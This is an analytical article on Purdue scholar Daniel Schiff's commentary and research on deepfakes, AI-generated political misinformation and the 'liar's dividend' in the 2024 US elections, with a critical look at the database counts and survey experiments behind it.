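# Daniel Schiff on deepfakes and AI misinformation in the 2024 US elections

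## Who Daniel Schiff is and what Schiff warned of before the vote

Daniel S. Schiff is a scholar of technology policy at Purdue University who studies how governments and companies govern artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 and 2024 he gave interviews and co-wrote articles about AI-generated content in American politics. He argued that deepfakes probably did not decide the 2024 presidential election, that politicians can protect themselves by calling true reports fake, and that platform rules, state laws and public attention helped limit the harm.

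Daniel Schiff is an assistant professor of technology policy at Purdue University and co-directs the Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL), according to the university's profile *Daniel S. Schiff*. He came to the subject through philosophy, which he studied at Princeton. His *Curriculum Vitae* also lists a master's degree in social policy, four years of research work for the Philadelphia Education Fund, and a 2022 doctorate in public policy from Georgia Tech, with a dissertation on who sets the agenda for AI policy in the United States. He then spent about a year on leave at JPMorgan Chase, leading its work on responsible AI. His interests include education, labor and policing as well as misinformation, which he was studying before the 2024 campaign. In 2020, he and his co-authors were already presenting conference research on false claims that something is fake.

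Daniel Schiff did most of his election work with other researchers. His wife, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, is a political scientist at Purdue and co-directs the lab. Natália Bueno wrote with both of them about false claims that real content is fake. Christina Walker, then a Purdue doctoral student, worked with the couple on the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, the lab's coded collection of misleading political media.

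A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI that shows something that did not happen. A cheapfake misleads through ordinary editing or a false caption, without AI. An example is a real clip of a candidate, cut so that an answer seems to follow a different question. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for the benefit a public figure gains by falsely calling a true report fake. A politician can benefit this way even if nobody has made a deepfake, because voters who know convincing fakes exist find a denial easier to believe.

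### Why 2024 drew concern

Regulators and experts were worried about deepfakes more than a year before the vote. In August 2023 the Federal Election Commission opened public comment on a proposal to bring deepfakes under its ban on fraudulent representation in campaign advertising. In *Is That Real?*, McKenzie (2023) reported that political experts at the University of Virginia were concerned that operatives would hold back a fake attack ad until the last minute. That October Nancy Gibbs, who directs Harvard's Shorenstein Center, predicted that history would look back on 2024 as the first AI election, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023). The forecast rested on the public's new access to AI tools. Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, a review for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, pointed out that this was the first presidential election in which the general public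 could easily use AI to generate pictures, audio and video.

Days before New Hampshire's primary on January 23, 2024, thousands of voters received phone calls from what sounded like President Biden. The voice used a Biden catchphrase, "What a bunch of malarkey," and told Democrats that their votes would make a difference in November, not that Tuesday. WYSU (2024), a public radio station, noted that the message made little sense. The voice soon proved to be synthetic, and Bloomberg linked it to software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Looking back in December, Michigan Public (2024) described the call as the moment when fears about that year's elections around the world became real.

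Paul Carpenter, a street magician, told Boston reporters for CBS News' *Could you spot a deepfake video?* (2024) that he had created the audio. Tuquero reports that it took him 20 minutes and cost a dollar. On February 8 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone traffic, banned AI-generated voices in robocalls. By December the political consultant who had hired Carpenter was facing a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The episode showed that one person with a small budget could fake a statement by a president and deliver it to thousands of voters. The number of calls does not establish that anyone stayed home because of them.

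### The hopes of November 2023

Schiff's main published statement from before the election year is a joint op-ed with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, which argued that chatbots might help people take part in politics and was not about deepfakes or misinformation. *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) appeared on November 7, 2023, in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Many places tell voters little about candidates or ballot questions, and existing voter guides can be hard to navigate. A chatbot could ask people about their beliefs, match the answers to parties and candidates, explain a proposal, or summarize how a council member had voted on school funding. It could also find a citizen's representative and draft a letter to them.

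The authors said clearly that systems at the time could not do this reliably. A language model produces text from statistical patterns in its training data, so it may invent a politician or misstate a real one's position. Its output also appeared to lean politically, and the rules on privacy and payment for training data were unsettled.

They had some evidence of their own on the letter-writing idea. In June 2023 their lab surveyed American adults. Of these, 99% had heard of systems like ChatGPT and 68% had tried one, while half had never contacted an elected representative. Some respondents read an email to a state legislator about an education funding bill and were told that ChatGPT had written it. A control group read the same email without being told this. Those who knew about the AI were significantly more likely to support individuals and advocacy groups using it to write to politicians.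 The researchers had also expected them to become more willing to write to politicians themselves, but they did not.

Another group read a warning that mass AI-written mail could lead politicians to doubt whether a person wrote a message. These respondents thought legislators would pay less attention to such emails and find them less persuasive, but they still supported the practice. Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff connected this with a "trust paradox", in which people back a technology they distrust because they expect it to improve or see no good alternative. They also found less support for AI letters among people who already trusted government or had dealt with it before, perhaps because they would rather keep the influence they had. The survey measured attitudes and did not track whether anyone wrote to a legislator. It gives little support to the hope that an easier tool will bring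 in people who have stayed out of politics.

### Talks, op-eds and press reports in 2024

Schiff gave several talks on these subjects. The *In the Media* section of his website lists recordings of a 2023 talk at Penn State on what deepfakes can teach about the responsible use of synthetic data, a 2024 Caltech seminar on how well labels on deepfakes work, and a 2024 panel on misinformation for the Academic Alliance for AI Policy. Little beyond the title is available for the talk with the most promising title, "The Rise of AI-Powered Politics", which Schiff lists as a 2024 talk for the Center for C-SPAN Scholarship and Engagement in West Lafayette. He lists no recording of it, so it cannot count as evidence of what he thought.

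On May 30, 2024, the Brookings Institution published another joint op-ed, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election year*, by Schiff, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Bueno (2024). They warned that public figures may gain support by falsely calling real scandals fake.

Two of the better-known press items quote Kaylyn Jackson Schiff rather than Daniel Schiff. The Scripps News report published as WPTV's *Viral celebrity deepfake ad warns of AI being used to 'trick you into not voting'* refers only to "Schiff" throughout its second half, but it means Kaylyn, who was interviewed with Walker. She told Scripps that people were starting to doubt political information in general and that some had already dismissed real images as deepfakes. Purdue University's *Research on the "Liar's Dividend" Gains Attention* shows that she also gave the CNN interview with Michael Smerconish.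 Daniel Schiff's CV lists both items under media coverage, which is fair for a joint research program, but they are not his own statements.

The same list does not separate stories that quote Schiff from stories that only cite the research. One entry is a report by the Indianapolis station WTHR on political deepfakes and voting in 2024. The National Desk is listed under four topics, including deepfakes, but all four links lead to the same story, whose headline is about Trump's plan for winning the AI race. Neither outlet's listing reliably shows that Schiff gave a warning about the 2024 vote.

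### The WISH-TV interviews

His own warnings are easiest to find in three interviews with WISH-TV, another Indianapolis station. *Purdue profs show how deepfakes could impact 2024 presidential election* is probably the earliest, because the lab's database held more than 400 items at the time, compared with over 500 in the Scripps report and 635 in the last WISH-TV interview. Purdue University's notice of the interview appears under 2024, and the interview treats the November vote as still to come, but the month is uncertain.

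Schiff began by showing the reporter voice generators that will speak any typed sentence, picture generators, and a tool that produces portrait photos of people who do not exist. Each time he pressed a button, a new face appeared. He explained that with one such face, or a thousand, he could set up social media profiles for or against a candidate. Unlike the New Hampshire call, which faked a politician's words, such profiles would make an opinion look widely held, and that may impress even a voter who would never fall for a forged speech. The demonstration showed that the faces are easy to make, but not that the profiles would have found an audience, which is harder to achieve.

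When asked what worried him most, Schiff named the possible use of deepfakes "to swing election results". He said they could do this by misinforming people about candidates' positions or the voting process, and by stirring up hostility between social or political groups. He did not say how likely he thought this was.

Schiff also said that a large portion of misinformation "comes domestically", from parties, campaigns, their proxies and independent groups with a stake in the result, although people tend to assume that hostile foreign actors are behind it. He agreed that there was plenty of foreign activity in elections around the world. But defenses built to catch foreign networks will do little about a clip that an American campaign posts under its own name.

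Schiff advised viewers to be careful with anything shocking or inflammatory, and with anything that confirms what they already suspect about a politician they dislike. Both researchers suggested confirming a claim with at least two other reputable news sources. The rule is sensible, and it also helps people recognize a true story that a politician has denied, because that story should also appear elsewhere. However, the rule is hardest to follow when a claim confirms people's suspicions, because, as Schiff's advice implies, that is when they are least inclined to check.

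By the second interview, WISH-TV's *Artificial intelligence content increases as election nears*, Schiff had campaign images to discuss. One showed Kamala Harris addressing a Chicago crowd under communist flags. He called it arguably satire but said some people might believe it. Another set, which Trump had reposted, showed Taylor Swift fans supporting him and ranged from credible to plainly symbolic. Schiff thought some posts aimed to rally supporters and others to create uncertainty about what was true. He gave the reporter a ten-item quiz on telling real from fake. The reporter scored seven, and Schiff said he had scored the same, "despite studying this stuff". The quiz was small, but guessing would average five if each item was a choice between real and fake.

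He was more specific here about what he feared, asking what was to stop Russia from putting out 1,000 images of fake ballots or illegal voters right around the election, even if nothing dramatic had happened so far. He prefaced this with "We don't know what will happen," so it is best read as a scenario he could not rule out.

The third interview, WISH-TV's *Deepfakes and disinformation increase online as election day nears*, probably dates from late October or the first days of November, because it mentions a Russian-made video of someone tearing up ballots marked for Trump, and Tuquero lists a PolitiFact check of such a video from October 25. By then, Schiff had counted 635 deepfakes aimed at the election. Most came from accounts with no tie to either campaign, and he could not say whether foreign actors, domestic actors, or domestic actors paid by foreign ones were behind them. He had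 also seen "something of an uptick" in sharing by the campaigns themselves, often of material that blurred the line between satire and misinformation.

Images about the vote count troubled Schiff most. One showed Biden pointing at a board with the words "Operation Steal Philadelphia", and Schiff thought someone could quite plausibly believe it. The ballot video is a weaker example of the AI threat, since Tuquero describes the Russian videos about voting in Pennsylvania and Georgia as relying on staging and actors. Schiff expected such material to linger after the election and planned to study whether any of it had affected the result. He exchanged emails with Tuquero on December 13, and in the article that followed he said no "massive eleventh hour campaign" had misled voters about polling places, a scenario close to the one he had raised in the second interview.

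### From hope to warning

It seems unlikely that Schiff changed his mind between the 2023 op-ed and the 2024 interviews, although they differ greatly in mood. He had been working on the liar's dividend for about three years when the op-ed came out. The op-ed is also about a different use of the technology. It discusses citizens using chatbots to become informed and be heard, and it does not mention deepfakes. Schiff's concerns in the op-ed are mostly about accidental errors, such as an invented politician or a wrong voting record, while those in the interviews are about deliberate deception.

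The op-ed and the interviews both assume that AI makes it easy to produce political expression in bulk. An advocacy group can help thousands of real people send a legislator thousands of different letters, and someone with a portrait generator can produce thousands of fake supporters. These may look much the same to the legislator reading the mail, and the 2023 survey found that people expected politicians to discount messages for that reason. The op-ed and the interviews differ on who should do the checking. In 2023, Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff wanted the groups using AI to ensure that messages were factual and reflected what citizens actually thought. An anonymous account spreading a forgery won't do that checking, and in the WISH-TV interview Schiff left it to viewers.

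## How much deepfakes influenced the election

In December 2024 emails to Tuquero, Schiff said that no large last-minute campaign about polling places had changed turnout in the election. He said that "this kind of misinformation" had been smaller in scope and was "unlikely to have been the determinative factor" in at least the presidential race. He also said that deepfakes had stirred up partisan animus, "seemingly quite effectively", and had helped to establish misleading or false ideas about the candidates.

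These remarks concern different effects. A deepfake can change a vote by making someone prefer another candidate. It can lower turnout, for instance by giving one side's supporters the wrong date. It can also harden hostility among people who have already chosen, without changing their votes. Schiff denied a large effect on turnout but thought there had been one on hostility. He was less explicit about changed votes. Taken literally, "this kind of misinformation" means false claims about polling places, but in an article about AI and the whole campaign it is natural to read the phrase more broadly.

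### Turnout and votes

Schiff's denial is easiest to defend for turnout. A false message about voting has to reach many people in the right area within a few days, and some of them will report it. PolitiFact published a check of the fake Biden call on January 22, the day before the New Hampshire primary. Tuquero writes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The call did not appear to make much difference, according to *The apocalypse that wasn't*, from Harvard's Ash Center. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest this is because the trick works only on someone who believes that the president is phoning them personally to ask them not to vote. These are all judgments, and measuring the effect would require comparing turnout among Democrats who received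 the call with turnout among similar Democrats who did not.

The usual argument about deepfakes' effect on votes is that nobody needed AI to mislead people in 2024. Paul Barrett of New York University (NYU) made this argument to Tuquero. Bruce Schneier of Harvard pointed out that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Ohio and about federal hurricane relief. Trump repeatedly used speeches and interviews to spread the false claim that illegal immigrants were coming to vote, and more than half of Americans told pollsters they were worried about noncitizens voting. Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College co-wrote a study that found AI images in the campaign spread less than traditional memes.

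This is good evidence that AI was a small part of the misinformation, but it doesn't show that AI changed no votes. In the Ohio case, Trump and JD Vance made the claim first, and large numbers of AI pictures of mistreated animals then appeared online. The pictures may have prolonged attention to the story, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the speeches.

Experiments also suggest limits on what a deepfake can do. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the more controversial an event in a deepfake was, the less credible people found it, so the fake scandals that could do the most damage are also the hardest to make voters believe. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) adds that in 2024 AI pictures still had visible flaws, such as hands with too many fingers, and campaign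 operatives feared that voters would punish them for using the technology. Neither of these conditions is permanent, so Schiff's conclusions about 2024 are a poor guide to later elections.

In *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election*, Farid and McIsaac (2024) debated the question in August. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that AI misinformation would definitely affect the election, though he did not know how much. His best argument was that the previous two presidential elections had been decided by tens of thousands of votes in a few states, so a fake that swayed very few voters could still matter. Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a think tank, also expected some effect, but less than people feared. By then 60% of states had completed their primaries without any meaningful disruption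 from AI.

Farid's main example was Slovakia's 2023 election. Two days before the vote, Michal Šimečka led the polls by four points. Then a fake recording spread in which he seemed to talk about rigging the election, and he lost by five. Farid accepted that nobody can say how much of the nine-point swing came from the recording. Polls can be wrong, and voters decide late for many reasons.

After the American election, Farid said in Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* (2024) that he did not think AI fakes had changed the outcome, but thought they had affected people's thinking. This is close to Schiff's position and consistent with Farid's forecast, since a definite effect of unknown size could be one vote or a million. The argument about margins is more useful because it explains why "unlikely to have been the determinative factor" is a modest claim. Deepfakes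 could have moved thousands of votes without changing the outcome if the winner's lead was larger.

### What the Purdue database records

Schiff's remarks about hostility and political narratives draw on the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2023) describe in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research*. The team began collecting in June 2023 and included incidents going back to 2017. They start with news reports about prominent deepfakes and follow the links to other articles and social media posts. An item qualifies if it features or comments on prominent political figures or groups, or on politically important issues and events.

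A person then codes each item by hand. For the image of Harris speaking under communist flags, which Schiff had discussed on television, a coder would record who posted it, how many followers they had, and how many people viewed, liked and shared it. The coder would also record whether the person sharing it had presented it as real and whether it contained visible errors. The coder would then answer more interpretive questions, such as what the image was for, what kind of harm it depicted, and who was the hero or villain in its story. Coders also look for news reports of actual harm. One of the few clear cases is a fake image of a bombing at the Pentagon, which caused a dip in the US stock market.

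The selection rules affect what can be learned from the database. The team left out audio-only fakes at first, partly because people tend to believe what they see, so a case like the New Hampshire robocall fell outside the first phase. They collected mostly English-language material from the United States. The published version of *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* reports that the team also excluded highly incendiary sexual or violent content, to protect people from psychological harm. That precaution is reasonable, but it removes some of the material most likely to be malicious. Because the team started from news coverage, the database would also miss fakes that circulated quietly in private groups.

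According to Tuquero, people made most of the deepfakes in the data as satire. Harming someone's reputation was the next most common purpose, followed by entertainment. Coders infer these purposes from the item, the post and the comments around it, and one item can have several purposes. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that this involves subjective judgment.

An item's purpose can also change when others share it. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a fake advertisement in which a clone of Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Michigan Public reported that its maker had posted it as a parody, but that Musk did not mention this. Coding the video as satire would reflect the maker's intention but not how the video appeared to many of Musk's followers.

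The database also brought the team press attention. The Atlantic featured Schiff, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Walker in an article titled *AI's Fingerprints Were All Over the Election*, according to a Purdue University notice of the same name. The notice describes their results as sillier and more complicated than expected. It credits the three jointly, so it doesn't show what Schiff himself said.

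### Four kinds of political deepfake

In November 2025, Schiff and five co-authors published *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025). They took 70 deepfakes about the 2024 presidential election from the database and classified each by whether it looked realistic and whether it showed its subject in a good or a bad light.

| Type | Realistic? | Portrayal | Share | Number implied |
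|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkfake | Yes | Negative | 11.6% | 8 |
| Glowfake | Yes | Positive | 10.1% | 7 |
| Foefake | No | Negative | 34.8% | 24 |
| Fanfake | No | Positive | 43.5% | 30 |

A darkfake is what most people imagine when they hear "deepfake", such as a forged video of a politician confessing to a crime. A glowfake might show a candidate giving a powerful speech that never took place. Foefakes use obvious fiction to attack, such as by depicting an opponent as Darth Vader, and fanfakes use it to praise. Several fanfakes in the sample used P'Nut, a squirrel that animal control officers had euthanized, to rally support for Trump. The implied counts add up to 69, so the team probably left one of the 70 items unclassified.

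More than three quarters of the deepfakes in the sample were unrealistic. If that holds more widely, the worry about voters who cannot tell real from fake applies to a minority of political deepfakes. Wack and colleagues suggest that unrealistic ones may influence people through humor, emotion and cultural references. Someone could enjoy a picture of a squirrel endorsing Trump, and feel a little warmer toward him, without believing it. This is plausible, but they did not test whether such deepfakes change anyone's feelings.

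The results only partly fit what Schiff told Tuquero about partisan animus. Fanfakes and glowfakes together make up 53.6% of the sample, so a small majority of these deepfakes praised someone. Praise may strengthen party loyalty, but that is different from hostility toward the other party. The foefakes fit his account better, since he had described the deepfakes as "extensions of traditional U.S. political narratives", with Harris as a communist or a clown and Trump as a fascist or a criminal.

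The sample is small. Even if it were random, eight darkfakes out of 69 would be compatible with a true share of about 6% to 21%. It is also unlikely to be random, given how the database grows, and the article does not explain how the team chose the 70 items. The same caution applies to the team's finding that people were no more likely to make darkfakes with newer tools than with traditional editing, because with so few darkfakes, only a very large difference would have shown up.

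### Other counts of the same election

Kapoor and Narayanan reached a stronger conclusion from different data. They examined all 78 cases in Wired magazine's collection of AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, one American candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a voice clone to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar to each of the other 39 without AI, using photo editors, video editors or voice actors, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

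They concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Making false claims was already easy, and the hard part is getting people to see and believe them. People look for claims that fit their existing views, so extra misinformation mostly reaches partisans who already agree. They also cited a News Literacy Project count in which cheapfakes about the 2024 American election outnumbered AI-generated items seven to one.

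The cost argument works well for a single item. A few hundred dollars would not have stopped the consultant behind the New Hampshire call. The argument is weaker for the scheme that worried Schiff before the vote, in which someone makes a thousand fake supporters, because a few hundred dollars for each would require a large budget. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that the profiles still need an audience, and AI does not reduce the cost of reaching one. They seem to be right about 2024, since Schiff himself reported no large last-minute campaign. But their argument is about changing minds. If false material mainly reaches people who already agree with it, it could still make them angrier, which is the effect Schiff thought he had seen.

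*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) compared the dates of deepfakes with those of 21 campaign events, such as debates and conventions. The team, based mainly at Northwestern University, gathered 414 items from the Purdue database, fact-checkers and news alerts, and kept 231 that had appeared on social media between May and December 2024. Deepfakes clustered around the events, and the link was strongest three to four days beforehand, which the team took as a sign that people were making deepfakes in anticipation.

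A single week may explain that pattern. Six days in mid-August account for 149 of the 231 deepfakes, including 50 on August 18 alone. That was three days before one listed event, the start of the Democratic convention on August 21, and four days before another, Harris's acceptance of the nomination on August 22. The correlations were also weak, at no more than 0.21 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and Postiglione and colleagues say clearly that these correlations do not establish a cause.

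Their figures for the final days support Schiff. The team recorded no deepfakes aimed at only one party in the week before Election Day, and found no surge before the vote. However, they had dropped 59 of the original items because these were no longer online. Platforms are most likely to remove posts such as convincing lies about voting, so the lack of one-party deepfakes in the data is weaker evidence than it seems. Part of the collection also came from the Purdue database, so it is not fully independent of Schiff's evidence.

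Their figures on parties are also easy to misread, because the team calls the subjects of deepfakes "targets" but coded who appeared in an item, not whether it was hostile. Republicans were the subject of 51.5% of the deepfakes and Democrats of 35.5%, with both parties in the rest. If fanfakes were as common in this collection as in the sample by Wack and colleagues, many of the Republican "targets" were shown favorably.

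The NYU researchers doubted that anyone had enough data to judge how much deepfakes had influenced the election. *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) describes their attempt to build an archive of AI use in American campaigns. They asked political consultants for examples, but few sent any. They then searched Meta's and Google's advertising libraries by hand for a small gray "digitally created" label, because the downloadable data did not include it. They ended up with 71 examples. They thought the Purdue collection, which they put at just under 500, was nowhere near representative of what was online. Schiff had given a figure of 635 before the vote, so they may have used an older count, but their objection would apply to either number.

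Brennen and colleagues accepted that the worst predictions had not come true and that they had seen no widespread use of AI to deceive voters in the general election. But they objected to treating this as proof that AI did not matter, and singled out for criticism the claim that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Their archive included cases from smaller races, among them deceptively altered images by a candidate for governor. Schiff's limit of "at least the presidential election" is sensible because a local race has fewer voters and reporters, so a fake might need to persuade fewer people and be more likely to go unnoticed.

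Some commentators judged the influence of deepfakes without waiting for data. Chow (2024), in *AI's Underwhelming Impact On the 2024 Elections*, called the effects modest on October 30, six days before the vote. News coverage is also a poor measure of how common deepfakes were. *Part V*, a post-election update from the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, reports a collection of about 46,000 American news articles that mentioned AI, deception and the election. That is hundreds of articles for every case in the NYU archive.

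### Why counting incidents cannot measure persuasion

Suppose researchers had a complete list of every political deepfake from 2024. To find out how many votes they changed, the researchers would still need to do this calculation:

*votes changed = the sum, over all deepfakes, of (voters who saw it × share of them whose vote it changed)*

Deepfakes can differ enormously in reach, so the month with the most incidents may not be the month with the most views. In the data from Postiglione and colleagues, engagement peaked at 79.9 million views on July 21, the day Biden left the race. By far the most deepfakes appeared in August, in the week before the Democratic convention, but those deepfakes drew an average of 22,809 likes, compared with 60,978 at other times.

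View counts are only a rough guide to how many voters saw a deepfake, because they include people abroad, people who cannot vote and people who scrolled past. The deepfake's effect on those voters is much harder to measure, because that requires comparing people who saw it with similar people who did not. Walker and colleagues explain why this is difficult outside a laboratory. Voters see a great deal of content over many months, including replies and corrections, and different groups react differently. A laboratory experiment provides the comparison by randomly assigning what people see, but researchers often make the deepfakes themselves and show them in artificial conditions. The database contains real deepfakes but has no comparison group.

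Wack and colleagues warn that darkfakes and fanfakes may have completely different effects, so a study that combines them could find almost no effect even if one type mattered a great deal. Fanfakes were nearly four times as common as darkfakes in their sample, so a strong effect from darkfakes could easily be hidden in the average.

The same problem affects Schiff's claim about hostility, which has the least direct evidence of any part of his verdict and which he qualified with "seemingly". If people share a picture of Harris as a communist because they already dislike her, the picture is partly a result of hostility, and researchers cannot tell from a database whether it is also a cause. A proper test would measure how people feel about the other party before and after they see such images, and compare them with a group that sees something else.

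Of these studies, Postiglione and colleagues' came closest to measuring influence on the election, by analyzing comments under the deepfakes. They used a small language model to sort the comments by party and found that anti-Republican comments fell from 21% to 15% in the three days before Harris accepted the nomination. This is weak evidence against Schiff's claim, because people who comment on political posts are not typical voters and the study found only one dip before one event. None of these studies has a comparable figure that supports his claim.

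## False claims of fakery and the loss of trust

Deepfakes could have mattered in 2024 even if they changed few votes, because their existence gives politicians a way to deny true reports. Schiff, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Bueno argued this in a May 2024 Brookings op-ed, where they raised concerns about the "more extensive indirect impacts" of AI content on what people trust and believe. The op-ed offers evidence that false denials work but no measurement comparing the indirect and direct harm, so "more extensive" is a judgment.

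People who doubt that deepfakes persuade voters can still accept the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan play down AI's role in political misinformation in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but they list the liar's dividend among the real dangers of synthetic media.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability. It equals one minus a viewer's confidence that a recording of unproven origin is genuine, and it represents how much room a politician has to deny the recording. If viewers are 80% sure that such recordings are genuine, the dividend is 20%. If news about deepfakes lowers their confidence to 60%, the dividend doubles to 40%. This is awkward for researchers who warn the public about deepfakes, as Schiff did on WISH-TV. He and his co-authors conceded in the op-ed that raising awareness can also increase uncertainty and distrust.

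### Two ways a false claim might work

The op-ed is based on *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), a study to which the same three researchers contributed equally. They proposed two mechanisms.

The researchers called one approach "informational uncertainty". The politician suggests that nobody can be sure what is true any more, so voters who want to be accurate hold back from judging. For example, in 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos and that people should be patient. The researchers expected this approach to work best on people in the political middle.

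The other mechanism is "oppositional rallying", in which the politician blames enemies for the story, giving supporters a reason to stay loyal. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said his opponents were releasing "phony tapes" to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony, although experts had confirmed that recordings of him insulting women and Black people were real. The team expected oppositional rallying to work best on members of the politician's own party.

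### What the experiments did and found

The team ran five online survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, after a pilot in August 2020. Each participant learned about a real incident in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* identifies the four politicians as Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, both Democrats, and Tim James and Todd Akin, both Republicans. In two experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark and others read a transcript. The other three used text only.

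Participants then saw a randomly assigned response that the researchers had written for the politician. In four experiments the politician stayed silent, said that "you can't know what's true these days", or blamed opponents for a misleading attack. The remaining experiment compared the claim that you can't know what's true with an apology and with a denial that did not mention misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

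The op-ed's main figure comes from the people who read a transcript in February 2021. When the politician stayed silent, 44% of them disagreed or strongly disagreed that they would support him. When he falsely claimed misinformation, 32% to 34% did. The supplement breaks the answers down by party, and combining the groups shows which other answers became more common.

| Politician's response | Would not support | Neutral | Would support |
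|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Nobody can know what is true | 32% | 40% | 28% |
| Opponents are to blame | 34% | 40% | 26% |

For every 100 readers, the claim removed 10 to 12 opponents but added only two to four supporters, so most of the net movement was into the middle. The dividend in this experiment was mainly a loss of opposition, which is worth less on election day than the "public support boost" the op-ed describes. Opposition fell from 44% to 32%, but each group had only about 400 people, so the true drop could plausibly be as small as five points or as large as 19. In a repeat in November 2022, opposition fell from 58% to about 49%, which makes the finding more secure.

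In the four experiments that compared these responses with silence, politicians who claimed uncertainty after a text report of a scandal gained an average of 0.17 standard deviations in support, and those who blamed opponents gained 0.21. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers in political psychology treat an effect of 0.2 as medium-sized. However, participants read about the scandal and the rebuttal almost together, whereas real voters may hear about the scandal many times before they hear the denial.

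Silence is also a weak comparison, because almost any reply might do better. In October 2021 the team therefore tested the uncertainty claim against other replies. It beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations but a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance. The op-ed reports the comparisons with silence and apology but not the one with plain denial. That omission matters because politicians were denying scandals long before deepfakes. In the study, Schiff and colleagues acknowledged that today's dividend may be no larger than the one earlier liars enjoyed. They also suggested that plain denials may work better now because people already expect misinformation, but their data cannot show which explanation is right.

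Blaming opponents raised support for the politician in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations among members of his own party and by 0.17 among members of the other. Members of the other party moved on average from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" when asked whether they would support him, which is unlikely to win many votes. Independents responded no more to the uncertainty claim than members of the politician's party did. The results show that both kinds of claim can work, but they do little to confirm the proposed mechanisms, which the team had expected to affect different people.

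It is also unclear how often the claims made people doubt the story. According to Purdue University, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff said on CNN that a candidate can create uncertainty about whether a scandal happened. But three of the four experiments that compared the claims with silence found no significant change in belief. The fourth asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Some participants may have believed the story but still liked the politician more for being willing to fight the press.

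In the spring of 2021, the team tested fact-checking as a remedy. Some participants read the false claim and then a statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organization confirming the original report. The claim alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, and the fact-check reduced that gain to about zero. This is encouraging, but the gain was barely distinguishable from no effect, so the fact-check had little to remove. Outside an experiment, voters also have to come across the correction. When the researchers offered these participants further material about spotting fake news and deepfakes, fewer than 2% clicked on it.

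### Video, and what changed after 2022

False claims of fakery mostly failed against video, even though the idea of the liar's dividend came from worries about fake video. The team tested both claims in both video experiments, and three of the four tests found no significant gain in support. In the fourth, from November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. The wording may explain part of the gap between text and video, because a politician had to allege a deepfake when responding to a video but only had to call the story false when responding to a text.

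Schiff and his co-authors thought that growing awareness of deepfakes might explain the exception. The share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% in the first video experiment to 8% in the second. But the second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was probably stronger, and used a different survey company. The Journalist's Resource tells reporters that the findings suggest the dividend grows as people become familiar with deepfakes. One positive result in four is weak evidence for that, and the supplement hints at the opposite, because among members of the other party, blaming opponents worked better on people who knew less about deepfakes.

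Mark Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, cautions that the experiments ended before deepfakes became widely popular. The text findings are probably still a fair guide to 2024, because whether voters believe a false denial of a written report does not depend on what they think AI can do. The video findings are much less reliable, because by then voters had seen two years of convincing AI images and had heard about the fake Biden call.

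A newer experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel, *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (2026), did find a liar's dividend for video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in a German sample real footage of an American state legislator slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, one legislator scored 4.39 after the false claim and 2.97 after the apology, and the other scored 4.07 and 3.01. Participants who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

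Grohmann and colleagues argue that the earlier conclusion about video was premature, because participants in that study had found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. Grohmann's team avoided this problem by using German participants who did not know the politicians. But Germans with no stake in Texas or Connecticut politics represent American voters poorly.

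A larger limitation is that the experiment had no condition in which the politician stayed silent. An apology confirms that the legislator was drunk at work, so the gap between lying and apologizing may reflect the harm of admitting it more than the benefit of lying. The team attributed only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings to the belief that the video was fake, which fits this explanation. The experiment shows that lying can help a politician more than confessing, even when there is video, but it does not overturn the earlier finding that lying about video usually helped no more than saying nothing.

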